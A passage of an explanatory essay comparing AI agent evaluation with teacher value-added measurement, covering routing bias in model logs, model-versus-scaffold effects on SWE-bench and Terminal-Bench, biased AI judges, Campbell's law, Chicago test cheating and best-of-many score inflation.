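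Rothstein estimates that sorting of this size would put about 25% of teachers in the wrong category, even in a best-case scenario. It would also give teachers a reason to refuse classes that hurt their scores. Chetty and colleagues don't dispute that individual errors matter, but they say that the turnover design can't measure them and that Rothstein's figures depend on extra assumptions. They allow that individual errors could be larger than he suggests. The two sides nearly agree about the average, but the size of individual errors, which matters most to a teacher facing dismissal, is still an open question.

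### Requests that go to different models

Companies sort work between models on purpose. A router is a program that chooses a model for each request, usually to save money on easy ones. Defaults sort requests too, and so do users who switch to a stronger model when a job looks hard. An invented log of 2,000 requests shows the effect:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests passed | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
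| Hard requests passed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All requests passed | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

The strong model is better at both kinds of work, but its pass rate in the log is 21.5 points lower than the cheap model's. If each model had handled all 2,000 requests, the cheap one would have passed 65% and the strong one 77.5%.

A company that knows how its router works can correct this. The strong model had a 10% chance of getting any easy request, so each easy request it got should count as ten, and its 95 easy passes become 950. It had a 90% chance of getting any hard request, so its 540 hard passes are divided by 0.9 and become 600. The total is 1,550 out of 2,000, which gives the correct pass rate of 77.5%. Principals can rarely say what chance a child had of ending up in a particular class, but a router can log the chance it used for each request.

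Weighting fails if a model has no chance of getting some requests. Many systems try a cheap model first and send its failures to a stronger one. In the example, the cheap model would solve 1,300 of the 2,000 requests. The strong model would get the remaining 700, of which 100 are easy and 600 hard, and solve about 455 of them if its success doesn't depend on the first attempt. Both models would show a pass rate of 65%. Reweighting can't reveal that the strong model is 12.5 points better, because the log contains no request that the cheap model solved and the strong model also tried.

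### Estimating quality from a routing log

Most logs don't record the router's probabilities, so researchers have tried to estimate them. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) describe how to train a better router from a log in which only one model answered each request. They turn the text of each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then use the embedding to estimate how likely the old router was to choose each model and how well each model would have done.

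They combine the two with a "doubly robust" formula. For each request, the formula starts from the predicted result. If the model handled the request, the formula adds the prediction error divided by the chance that the router would choose that model. Suppose the prediction for the strong model on easy requests is 85%, but the true figure is 95%. The model handled 100 of the 1,000 easy requests and beat the prediction by 10 points on average. Dividing by the 10% chance turns this into 100 points for each of those 100 requests, or 10 points averaged over all 1,000, so the estimate becomes 95%. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

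It also depends on two assumptions. Every model must have some chance of getting every kind of request, which rules out systems that send the strong model only the requests the cheap model failed on. The embedding must also capture everything that affected both the choice of model and the result. If users bring a request to the strong model because another model has already failed on it, the text of the request may not show that.

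Tsiourvas and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks where researchers had run every model on every prompt. They simulated a log by keeping only one model's answer to each prompt. On SPROUT, which has 44,241 prompts and 13 models, a standard router that ignored the sorting scored 66.9 when cost didn't count. A router trained on the corrected estimates scored 83.5, and the best version of their own method scored 85.0. A router trained on every model's answers scored 86.0.

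In the simulated log, however, a model was more likely to be chosen for a prompt if it had answered that prompt accurately. A real router has to choose before the answer exists. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring sorting can make results much worse, but it is weaker evidence of how well the correction would work on a company's own log.

### A biased scorer

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, study a company that has to choose one model for each kind of work within a fixed budget. They argue that its log has two separate faults. The router gave some models easier requests, and the recorded score may not measure what the company wants. In simplified form:

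*score in the log = true quality + easier requests + scorer's bias*

*score on a random sample = true quality + scorer's bias*

Rerunning a random sample of all requests on a model removes the advantage it gets when a router sends it easier ones. If the model scores 80% on the requests the router sent it and 70% on the random sample, the router's choices raised its score by 10 points. But if an AI judge is biased toward the model's style and adds 5 points to everything it writes, both scores will be 5 points too high. Rerunning more requests won't show whether those points come from bias or quality.

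Khosravi and Huo's method, CASE, estimates one correction per model from a limited number of reruns, and uses them where they could still change which model the company chooses. On LLMRouterBench, a benchmark that records each model's score on each prompt, choosing models from the simulated log lost about 5.0 points of quality out of 100 compared with the best choice. CASE reduced the loss to 3.4 points, and its reruns cost about $2.39. Unlimited reruns would have reduced it only to 3.2, because a single correction per model misses cases where the router favoured a model on one kind of work but not on others. If the scorer was also biased, even a perfect correction for sorting left a loss of 0.3 points.

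They also tested reweighting the log, which needs no reruns. With the router's true probabilities, this did about as well as CASE. With estimated probabilities it did worse, and the doubly robust version lost 4.4 points, only slightly less than the 5.0 lost with the uncorrected log. None of the datasets they used had recorded the true probabilities.

Their one real production log doesn't come from language models at all. It is KuaiRand, a record of how users responded to recommended videos. Eight groups of videos stand in for the models. Clicks play the part of the automatic score, and likes play the part of what the company really wants. The losses are in likes per 1,000 recommendations, compared with the best possible choice:

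| How to choose | Scored by clicks | Scored by likes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the log | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| CASE | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| Choose the most-used option | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Remove all assignment bias | 2.01 | 0 |

When clicks were the score, removing all the assignment bias gave the worst result, because that bias had partly cancelled the other one. When likes were the score, the same correction left no loss, but only because it then gives the true values by construction. CASE's advantage over trusting the log is small compared with the margins of error, and it almost disappears in the second column, where the data are noisier because likes are 36 times rarer than clicks.

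It isn't clear how closely video clicks resemble an AI judge's scores, but Khosravi and Huo found large errors in a judge too. They had GPT-4o mini judge 19,368 pairs of answers from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The judge agreed with the human vote 43% of the time, and it changed about a third of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. Its average error ranged from about 17 points against some models to 18 points in favour of others. Errors of that size could put many models in the wrong order, even if requests were assigned at random.

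The experiments with teachers had the same limit. They assigned classes to teachers at random but still judged the results by tests, so a teacher who raises scores by drilling pupils in the style of the test would look just as good under random assignment.

### What can stand in for last year's score

On a benchmark, other agents' results on the same task can serve as the equivalent of a pupil's prior test score. A company's requests usually arrive once and go to one model, so no other results are available. The text of the request is a partial substitute, but it is more like a pupil's recorded traits than a test result.

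A better substitute would be to run one fixed reference model on every request and adjust for whether it passes, but a single try per request isn't enough. Suppose the reference model has the same chances as the cheap model in the invented log, 90% on easy requests and 40% on hard ones. If we compare the two models separately on the requests the reference passed and on those it failed, and then average, the cheap model still comes out about 17 points ahead. One try is a poor guide to whether a request is easy or hard, because the reference passes many hard requests by luck and fails some easy ones. A pupil's prior score works better partly because a test has many questions. With twenty tries per request, the reference would pass about 18 times on an easy request and 8 times on a hard one, and the adjustment would remove most of the bias.

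Running both models once on a random sample of requests removes the sorting and would usually cost less than twenty tries on every request, so adjustment matters less for agents than for teachers, as long as someone can rerun the work. A company that can't, for example because its agents send emails or make payments, could let the router choose a model at random for a small share of suitable requests and log the probability of each choice.

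A company has to measure any control it uses before the model starts work. Logs often contain the length of the conversation and the number of retries, but both difficult tasks and weak models cause long conversations and retries. Adjusting for them would hide problems the model caused, much as adjusting a teacher's score for pupils' spring results would hide what the teacher did in the autumn.

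## Whether a model can be separated from its scaffold

Even when two models attempt the same tasks, a gap between their pass rates can come from their scaffolds or from how well each model suits its scaffold.

Labour economists face the same problem when they study pay. A well-paid engineer may be unusually productive, or may be an ordinary engineer at a firm that pays everyone well.

### Workers who change firms

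Most economists who study this use a model that John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis published in 1999. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain how it works. In simplified form, it is

*log wage = worker effect + firm effect + luck*

Because wages are in logarithms, a generous firm pays all its workers the same percentage more.

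Suppose firm A pays about 20% more on average than firm B. A may pay more for the same worker, or it may hire better workers. If people who move from B to A typically gain about 8% and people who move from A to B lose about 8%, then higher pay for the same worker explains about 8 of the 20 points, and better workers explain the rest. When nobody moves directly between A and B, economists can compare them through a third firm. If workers gain 5% when they move from B to C and 3% when they move from C to A, then A pays about 8% more than B for the same worker.

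If nobody ever joins or leaves a firm, no amount of data can show whether the firm pays generously or its workers are good. Economists therefore usually analyse only the largest group of firms linked by workers' moves, called the connected set. Value-added models with a constant for each school likewise depend on teachers who change schools.

Having few movers can also make firms appear to differ in pay when they don't. Suppose all firms pay equally well, but only one worker links each firm to the others. If that worker happens to earn 6% more after moving, perhaps because of extra overtime that year, the model will estimate that the new firm pays 6% more. Such errors are as often negative as positive, so they cancel out in an average, but a variance squares them, so they inflate the estimated variation between firms. The model will also underestimate what the new firm's workers would earn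 elsewhere by 6%, which makes firms that seem to pay well look as if they employ weak workers.

Economists call this limited mobility bias, and it can be large. Bonhomme and colleagues report that, in data from five countries, firms seemed to account for 12% to 24% of the variance in pay before correcting for it and 5% to 17% after. Good workers seemed to avoid generous firms in three of the five countries before the correction, but tended to work at them in all five afterward.

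Firms linked by worker moves can still be hard to compare. In *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026) found in Italian data that the estimated gap between two firms depends mostly on chains of moves through other firms. On average, 90.3% of the weight fell on chains that included at least one firm from a different industry than the two being compared. Estimates from different chains also differed by more than chance would explain. That can happen when a firm's pay favors some workers over others, so that no single number describes how generous the firm is.

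### Three parts of an agent's ability

On a leaderboard, a model that has run in several scaffolds plays the part of a worker who has changed firms. Bulut uses such models to split an agent's ability into three parts. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

*log-odds of solving a task = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty*

If the model effect is 1.0, the scaffold effect 0.4, the pair effect −0.2 and the difficulty 0.7, the log-odds of success are 0.5, or a 62% chance. The pair effect is the part of performance that the separate model and scaffold effects don't explain. It would be positive, for example, if a company had tuned the scaffold to its own model.

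The public runs of SWE-bench Verified are poor data for separating a model's effect from its scaffold's. They include 111 models and 65 scaffolds, but 93 of the models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the scaffolds ran with only one model. Bulut therefore also analyses a smaller set of runs, the connected core, in which every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran with at least two models.

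Finding the core takes several rounds of removing models with only one scaffold and scaffolds with only one model. Suppose models A and B both ran in scaffolds X and Y, model C ran in Y and Z, and model D ran only in Z. Removing D leaves Z with only C, so Z goes too. That leaves C with only Y, so C also goes, and only A and B in X and Y remain. On SWE-bench Verified, this process leaves 35 of the 166 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds.

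Bulut also applied the formula to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 29 of 55 models appear in more than one scaffold. This is how much of the variance in agents' ability belongs to each part:

| Runs analysed | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, core of 35 | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core of 98 | 91 | 5 | 4 |

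The figures for the SWE-bench core are imprecise because it has so few models and scaffolds. The 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for models, 2% to 39% for scaffolds and 2% to 14% for pairs, and the scaffold effect is not statistically significant. The intervals for all the Terminal-Bench runs are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for models, 4% to 14% for scaffolds and 2% to 6% for pairs.

The pair effect probably overstates how much models and scaffolds suit each other. It includes any difference that the labels don't record, such as a newer version of the scaffold or more attempts. If each pair ran only once, it also includes luck between runs. Broken result files can also inflate it, as two did in Bulut's analysis. One marked every task as failed, although the team had reported a score of 69.6%. When Bulut left both files in, the variance of the pair effects rose from 0.29 to 1.67.

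### When an assumption decides the split

The 38% that scaffolds seem to account for on all SWE-bench runs has a different cause from limited mobility bias, though the two look similar. Bulut's method is a mixed model, so it assumes that each of the three kinds of effect follows a normal distribution.

If a run's model and scaffold appear in no other run, the data can't show how much each contributed to the run's ability. Suppose that ability is 2 log-odds units above average. The mixed model divides the 2 units in proportion to the estimated variances, assigning 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. It would divide any other isolated run's ability in the same proportions. Isolated runs can't be used to check this split, because only the total affects how many tasks a run solves.

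Economists usually estimate each worker and firm separately, without assuming that the effects follow a bell curve. This method gives no estimate for an isolated firm and a noisy one for a firm with few movers, and the noise inflates firms' share of the variation in pay. In *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, Abowd and McKinney (2023) note that mixed models give an estimate for every worker and firm, however few links it has, and avoid this limited mobility bias by shrinking noisy estimates towards the average. They recommend that economists use mixed models more often. The drawback is that the same table mixes estimates based almost entirely on the bell-curve assumption with estimates based on data.

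The mixed model also assumes that good models don't systematically end up in good scaffolds. Abowd and McKinney warn that their version can't directly estimate whether good workers go to generous firms. On a leaderboard, well-funded teams may have both the strongest models and the best scaffolds. Teams also choose their model and scaffold together, so Bulut doesn't treat any of the effects as causal.

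The assumption explains only part of the difference between 38% and 14%. The estimated variance of scaffold effects was somewhat lower in the core than on all runs (0.85 against 1.19), but the variance of model effects was about three times as high (5.11 against 1.66). If models had varied only as much in the core as in all runs, scaffolds would have accounted for 30% of the variance there. Like reliability, a share of variance depends on which models are compared. Scaffolds will always look less important on a leaderboard that runs from weak old models to strong new ones, and they would matter more to a company choosing among three similar models.

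### Do the two effects simply add up?

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) proposed the formula without a pair effect, where an agent's ability is the model's ability plus the scaffold's. They fitted it to public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark on making software run faster. To test it, they left some combinations of model and scaffold out of the fit and predicted their results from how each part did in other combinations.

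Ge and colleagues scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. On SWE-bench Verified, their formula scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predicting from the task's difficulty alone and 0.949 for a model that had seen the hidden results. They concluded that an agent's ability splits into two independent parts.

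The predictions are good, but they are weak evidence that the model's and scaffold's abilities add up. Ge and colleagues also tested other ways of combining the two abilities on held-out individual results. Adding them scored 0.939, and using only the larger one scored 0.937. These formulas describe very different relationships between a model and its scaffold, but they predict almost equally well because most of the score comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

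Ge and colleagues also ranked 72 scaffolds, but 46 of them appear only once in their data. A scaffold that appears once with a strong model tends to get a high rating, as expected from the argument about isolated runs. Claude Code's low rating, 65th of 72, has better support, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in several other scaffolds than in Claude Code.

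By contrast, *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the audit of the SWE-bench leaderboard, finds that the effects of model and scaffold don't add up. It compares the scores of the same two scaffolds with different models. A scaffold made by the software company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent, a widely used open scaffold, when both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more when both ran Claude 4 Sonnet. If the effects added up, the two leads would be about the same. The difference between the two leads was statistically significant in six of nine such comparisons, and in two of them the better scaffold with one model was the worse one with another.

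Some of this may reflect different versions of a scaffold. EPAM's result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages three submissions that ranged from 198 to 314 tasks. With only the lowest, EPAM's lead over SWE-agent would have been 30 tasks, which is smaller than its lead with Claude 4 Sonnet. With only the highest, it would have been 146, almost three times the lead with Claude 4 Sonnet. Still, five of the nine comparisons remained significant when the researchers used the best submission of each pair.

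The audit also reports that a simple sum of model and scaffold effects explains 98.9% of the variation in scores across 20 combinations. This is weak evidence that the effects are additive. With ten scaffolds and seven models, the sum has 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

Bulut's test supports a middle position. Dropping the pair effect made the formula fit clearly worse on both benchmarks, so model and scaffold effects aren't exactly additive, but the pair effect is small compared with the differences between models. In the SWE-bench core, the standard deviation is about 2.3 log-odds units for models, 0.9 for scaffolds and 0.56 for pairs. These sizes partly reconcile the other two studies. A pair effect of 0.56 can easily change which of two scaffolds is better, because scaffolds don't differ much, but it rarely changes which of two models is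 better. When Bulut compared two models that had run in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 cases, and the gaps were small in both.

But a pair effect of 0.56 raises a 50% chance of success to 64%, and the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified span only 8.8 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the typical pair effect is 0.31, which raises a 50% chance to 58%. Adding the separate model and scaffold effects therefore gives a good estimate of how a new combination will do, but it isn't precise enough to choose between the leaders.

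Bulut's predictions show this too. For untried combinations of a model and scaffold that had each run elsewhere, the predicted pass rate was off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't help on SWE-bench Verified.

*Finding the Right Fit* (October 2026) suggests why scaffolds suit some models better than others. It reports that models start almost all repairs of their own mistakes, so success often depends on whether the scaffold reports a failure in a form the model can use. If a command hangs and the scaffold has no time limit, the model gets no response. A scaffold may also stop a run because the model seems stuck, just before the model would have corrected a badly formed request. A scaffold like that hurts a model that often makes such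 mistakes but recovers well much more than a model that rarely makes them.

### Experiments that cross models and scaffolds

Teams chose which combinations of model and scaffold to submit, which weakens all the leaderboard evidence. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 percentage points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%.

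However, each combination ran only 15 tasks, once each, so a shift of 26.7 points is a difference of 4 tasks. The standard error of a pass rate near 50% on 15 tasks is about 13 points, and this was the largest of 18 possible shifts, so luck could have produced much of it. The researchers found no significant differences and treat the figures only as estimates. The figures are weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models, even on τ-bench.

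The same paper reports a much clearer result on its own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from a faulty data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. With it, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then ran seven models on one of the tasks in two scaffolds. In the original, all seven submitted identical, completely correct records. In a version that left these steps to the model, four still got everything right, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 scored 0.

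No fixed model effect fits both sets of results, because the models perform equally in one scaffold and very differently in the other. The zeros don't prove that the weak models make bad decisions, since the second scaffold also required them to reproduce all the records, and some failed at that step.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger experiment on safety scores, with six models and 60,112 results. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from four sets, which tested for biased answers, false beliefs, wrong refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them). One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, one added a critic, and one, called map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate workers and combined their answers.

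Averaged over all models, the first two scaffolds lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points each, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance in results, against 15.1% for the choice of question set. Gringras also found that the scaffolds clearly didn't affect all models equally. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average change across all models was only 0.4 points. Among the five models with complete data, Llama 4 had the lowest safety score when answering directly and the second highest with map-reduce.

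The 0.5% isn't comparable with Bulut's 14% for scaffolds. Bulut divides up the variance in agents' underlying ability, whereas Gringras divides up the variance in single answers, each scored safe or unsafe. Single answers vary a lot by chance, so even large effects explain little of their variance. The four set-ups gave safe answers 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% of the time. These differences account for about 0.4% of the variance in single answers, though a drop of 7 points would still matter to anyone running the system.

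Part of the effect of map-reduce comes from how it changes the question. Three of the four sets were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it wrote the workers' instructions. Even without this scaffold, removing the options from the same questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The lower scores may therefore reflect the changed questions rather than less safe behavior. Any comparison of scaffolds runs this risk, because a scaffold can change the task as well as help with it.

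The scaffolds were also simple versions that Gringras wrote for the study, so a company's own scaffold could behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, built much of the test system. Leaving out its results reduced the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Reference scaffolds and deliberate crossing

Anyone with the budget can run a model in a second scaffold, whereas schools have to wait for teachers to move. The simplest remedy is to run every new model in one common scaffold, so that all models have at least one result under the same conditions. Terminal-Bench's developers did this with a scaffold called Terminus 2, and mini-swe-agent serves the same purpose on SWE-bench Verified.

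Bulut checked the model effects by estimating them from every scaffold except Terminus 2 and comparing them with the models' results in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across 25 models. Ge and colleagues had found 0.974 in a similar check, but they had left the Terminus 2 runs in the estimates, so the same results went into both sides of the comparison.

A common scaffold makes models comparable but doesn't show how good the other scaffolds are. To measure those, Bulut suggests running a few strong models in every new scaffold. For a leaderboard with 20 models and 10 scaffolds, testing every combination would take 200 runs. Running all 20 models in the common scaffold and three of them in each of the other nine would take 47. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a full SWE-bench Verified run at $350 to $500, so this would cut the total cost from at least $70,000 to between about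 $16,000 and $24,000.

Three models give an imprecise comparison, though, because the difference between a model's results in the new scaffold and the common one includes a pair effect for each. If the variance of pair effects is 0.31, as in the SWE-bench core, the standard error of the comparison between the two scaffolds is √(2 × 0.31 / 3), or about 0.45 log-odds units, however many tasks each model attempts. That is half the typical difference between scaffolds. Using six models would lower it to 0.32.

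Shorter tests could offset the extra work of testing more models. Once a benchmark's task difficulties are known, an evaluator can choose each next task based on how the agent has done so far. Bulut simulated this on recorded results and found that 25 tasks chosen this way, out of 500, predicted a run's pass rate with an average error of 3.2 points. This is precise enough to compare most scaffolds, but not the leading entries on a leaderboard.

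The common scaffold isn't neutral either, because it may suit some models better than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues for using one fixed scaffold to compare models, but also gives an example of this risk. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold. Adding a search tool to an otherwise identical scaffold raised scores by about 2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A scaffold that handles most of the task itself would be an even worse choice, since it can make very different models score about the same, as ComtradeBench's original scaffold did.

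Two or three common scaffolds of different kinds would be safer than one. They would also help with a problem that is likely to grow as companies train models together with specialised scaffolds. Ge and colleagues warn that their formula may then stop working. A model trained in its developer's scaffold may do badly in every common one, and a comparison in a single neutral scaffold would underrate it for customers who will use it with the developer's scaffold.

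An evaluator also has to repeat runs to tell a real interaction between model and scaffold from luck. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, model version, time limit and random seeds the same for every scaffold, and estimates the variation between repeated runs separately from the interaction. The SWE-bench audit found that only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified named a single model in a usable form, and it recommends a standard record of each entry's model, scaffold, scaffold version and number of attempts.

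A company that has settled on a scaffold doesn't need to know how much of its agent's success comes from the model. It can test each candidate model in that scaffold and choose the best. But the scaffold may favor the current model, since the company probably wrote its prompts and tools around that model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) and *When Agents Fail* (2026) both test models across several scaffolds, and the second reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. A new model that narrowly loses in the old scaffold may therefore be worth testing again with prompts adapted to it.

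## How developers and agents respond to being scored

Most of the studies so far measured teachers and models when little depended on the result. Once a job, a bonus or a sale depends on a score, people change what they do to get a good one. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to track. This became known as Campbell's law.

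Rating nobody has a cost too, because people who share one result have less reason to work for it.

### When a team shares one reward

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose two teachers share a bonus that depends on their pupils' joint results. Extra effort costs a teacher the equivalent of $600 and raises the bonus by $1,000, which the two split equally. This is what one teacher gains:

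| | Partner works | Partner coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Work | $1,000 − $600 = $400 | $500 − $600 = −$100 |
| Coast | $500 | $0 |

Whatever the partner does, each teacher is $100 better off coasting. If both coast they get nothing, although each could have gained $400.

Changing the split doesn't help. For both teachers to have full reason to work, each one's pay would have to rise by the whole $1,000 their effort adds, so the school would have to pay out $2,000 for every $1,000 the team earned. Holmström proved that no rule that shares out exactly what the team earns can give every member the right incentive.

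His solution was to bring in an outsider who keeps the money when the team falls short. If a school pays two teachers $1,000 each when their joint result reaches a level that takes effort from both, and nothing otherwise, a teacher who coasts loses the whole bonus. But one unlucky test day can cost both teachers the bonus, and a teacher who expects the other to coast has no reason to work.

Another solution is to measure what each person adds. This is a reason to use individual scores even when they are noisy, but only if teachers respond by teaching better.

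### Why a validated score can stop working

Studies done under low stakes can't show whether value-added scores would still predict pupils' results if teachers aimed at the test.

Suppose teacher A's pupils learn 1.2 points of maths per hour of teaching and teacher B's learn 1.0. After ten hours they score 12 and 10, which matches what they learned. Then the school ties a bonus to the score. B spends four of the ten hours drilling the types of question that usually come up, which adds 2 points an hour to the score but teaches nothing lasting. B's score is 6 + 8 = 14, higher than A's 12, although B's pupils learned half as much.

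Drilling raises scores because testing agencies reuse question types so that they can compare one year's scores with the next. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal propose paying teachers according to how many pupils elsewhere, who started the year at the same level, each of their pupils beats. A pupil who beats 60 of 100 similar pupils earns the teacher 0.6 of a unit of pay. Since only the order matters, the agency can write a completely new test every year. Barlevy and Neal show that, under certain conditions, teachers then put the right amount of effort into each pupil. However, the scheme doesn't reward anything the tests don't cover.

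Private firms mostly avoid the problem because they rarely tie performance pay to objective measures, as a VoxEU column on test-based accountability in American schools points out. This is odd, since supporters of the policy wanted schools to copy business.

### Cheating in Chicago

Some teachers raised scores by cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for cheating in the Chicago public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly test from 1993 to 2000. One warning sign was a class whose scores jumped one year and then barely rose, or fell, the next. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

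Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classes that showed both and subtracted the number they would expect without cheating. If 5% of 1,000 honest classes show each sign and the signs are unrelated, two or three classes will show both. If 15 do, teachers or administrators probably cheated in about 12. Jacob and Levitt found cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4% to 5% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, since the method misses subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

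Several checks support the result. When the researchers shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. Classes with big gains and ordinary answers kept most of their gains the next year, while classes with suspicious answers lost most of theirs. In spring 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that scores fell sharply in the classes the method had marked as likely cheaters. Classes with large gains but no sign of cheating kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random.

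Cheating also increased with the incentive to cheat. In 1996 the district began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and requiring pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others. It was most common in third grade, the only grade where teachers could give the test to their own pupils.

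Cheating also damages other teachers' value-added scores. In the basic equation, about 0.7 of last year's score carries over into this year's prediction. If a fourth-grade teacher adds 10 false points to every pupil's score, the prediction for fifth grade will be 7 points too high, and an honest fifth-grade teacher will look 7 points worse than they are.

### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law that made test-based accountability national, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a set standard. If the standard is 50 points, a school gains nothing by raising a pupil from 20 to 35, or from 70 to 85, but it gains a pass by raising one from 48 to 51.

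*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined how Chicago schools responded to the district's own reforms in 1996 and to the federal law that took effect in 2002. It compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Both reforms raised reading and maths scores noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest.

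A value-added score mostly removes the incentive to focus on pupils near a pass mark, because a point gained by any pupil counts the same. Teachers still have an incentive to concentrate on the pupils who are easiest to improve. Similarly, if a company approves any agent that passes 80% of tasks, developers have good reason to work on the tasks their agent nearly solves and ignore the hardest ones.

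### Better results in Washington, but not across the states

The best evidence that high stakes can help comes from Washington, D.C., where the school district introduced a rating system called IMPACT in 2009. It combined classroom observations with other measures, including value-added scores for the minority of teachers whose subjects and grades had suitable tests. Teachers rated "minimally effective" two years in a row lost their jobs. Those rated "highly effective" could receive bonuses of up to $25,000, and a permanent raise if they earned the rating again.

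*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compares teachers who scored just above a cutoff with those who scored just below it. Noise in the scores made it close to random which side a teacher landed on. Teachers just below the "effective" cutoff were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' ratings. Teachers who had just qualified for a large bonus, and could earn a raise by repeating the rating, improved by 0.24 standard deviations.

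Dee and Wyckoff measured the improvement mostly on IMPACT's own scale, so part of it could reflect teachers learning what observers wanted to see. They also compared only teachers close to a cutoff, who had the most reason to respond.

Across the country, the reforms did much less. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues, 2023) compared pupils' results before and after states introduced new evaluation systems, using the differences in when states did so. The average effect was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations, about a tenth of what a pupil gains in maths from a teacher one standard deviation better than average.

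The most likely explanation for the difference is that Washington acted on its ratings, while most states, like Michigan, kept rating nearly everyone effective. But Bleiberg and colleagues found little sign that states with more rigorous systems did better, so Washington may also have had advantages that are hard to copy, such as money for bonuses and a supply of good replacement teachers.

### The best of twenty equal versions

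A teacher gets one score a year, but an AI company can test twenty versions of a model and publish the score of the best one.

Suppose all twenty versions are equally good and the luck in their scores follows a bell curve. Any one score has about a 96.6% chance of being less than 1.82 standard errors too high. The chance that all twenty are is 0.966 to the twentieth power, or about 50%, so about half the time the best score is more than 1.82 standard errors too high. On average, the best score is 1.87 standard errors too high, slightly more than 1.82, because it is occasionally extremely lucky.

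| Equal versions tested | How far the best score is too high, on average (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

At a pass rate of 75% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the best of twenty versions would score up to 3.6 points above its true pass rate. The actual gap would be smaller because all twenty versions would attempt the same tasks, but the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified span only 8.8 points.

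### The dispute over Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's votes between pairs of AI models into scores. The chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores, and a model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the time. Arena has much in common with the scheme Barlevy and Neal proposed for teachers, because it gets new questions every day and its scores depend only on comparisons.

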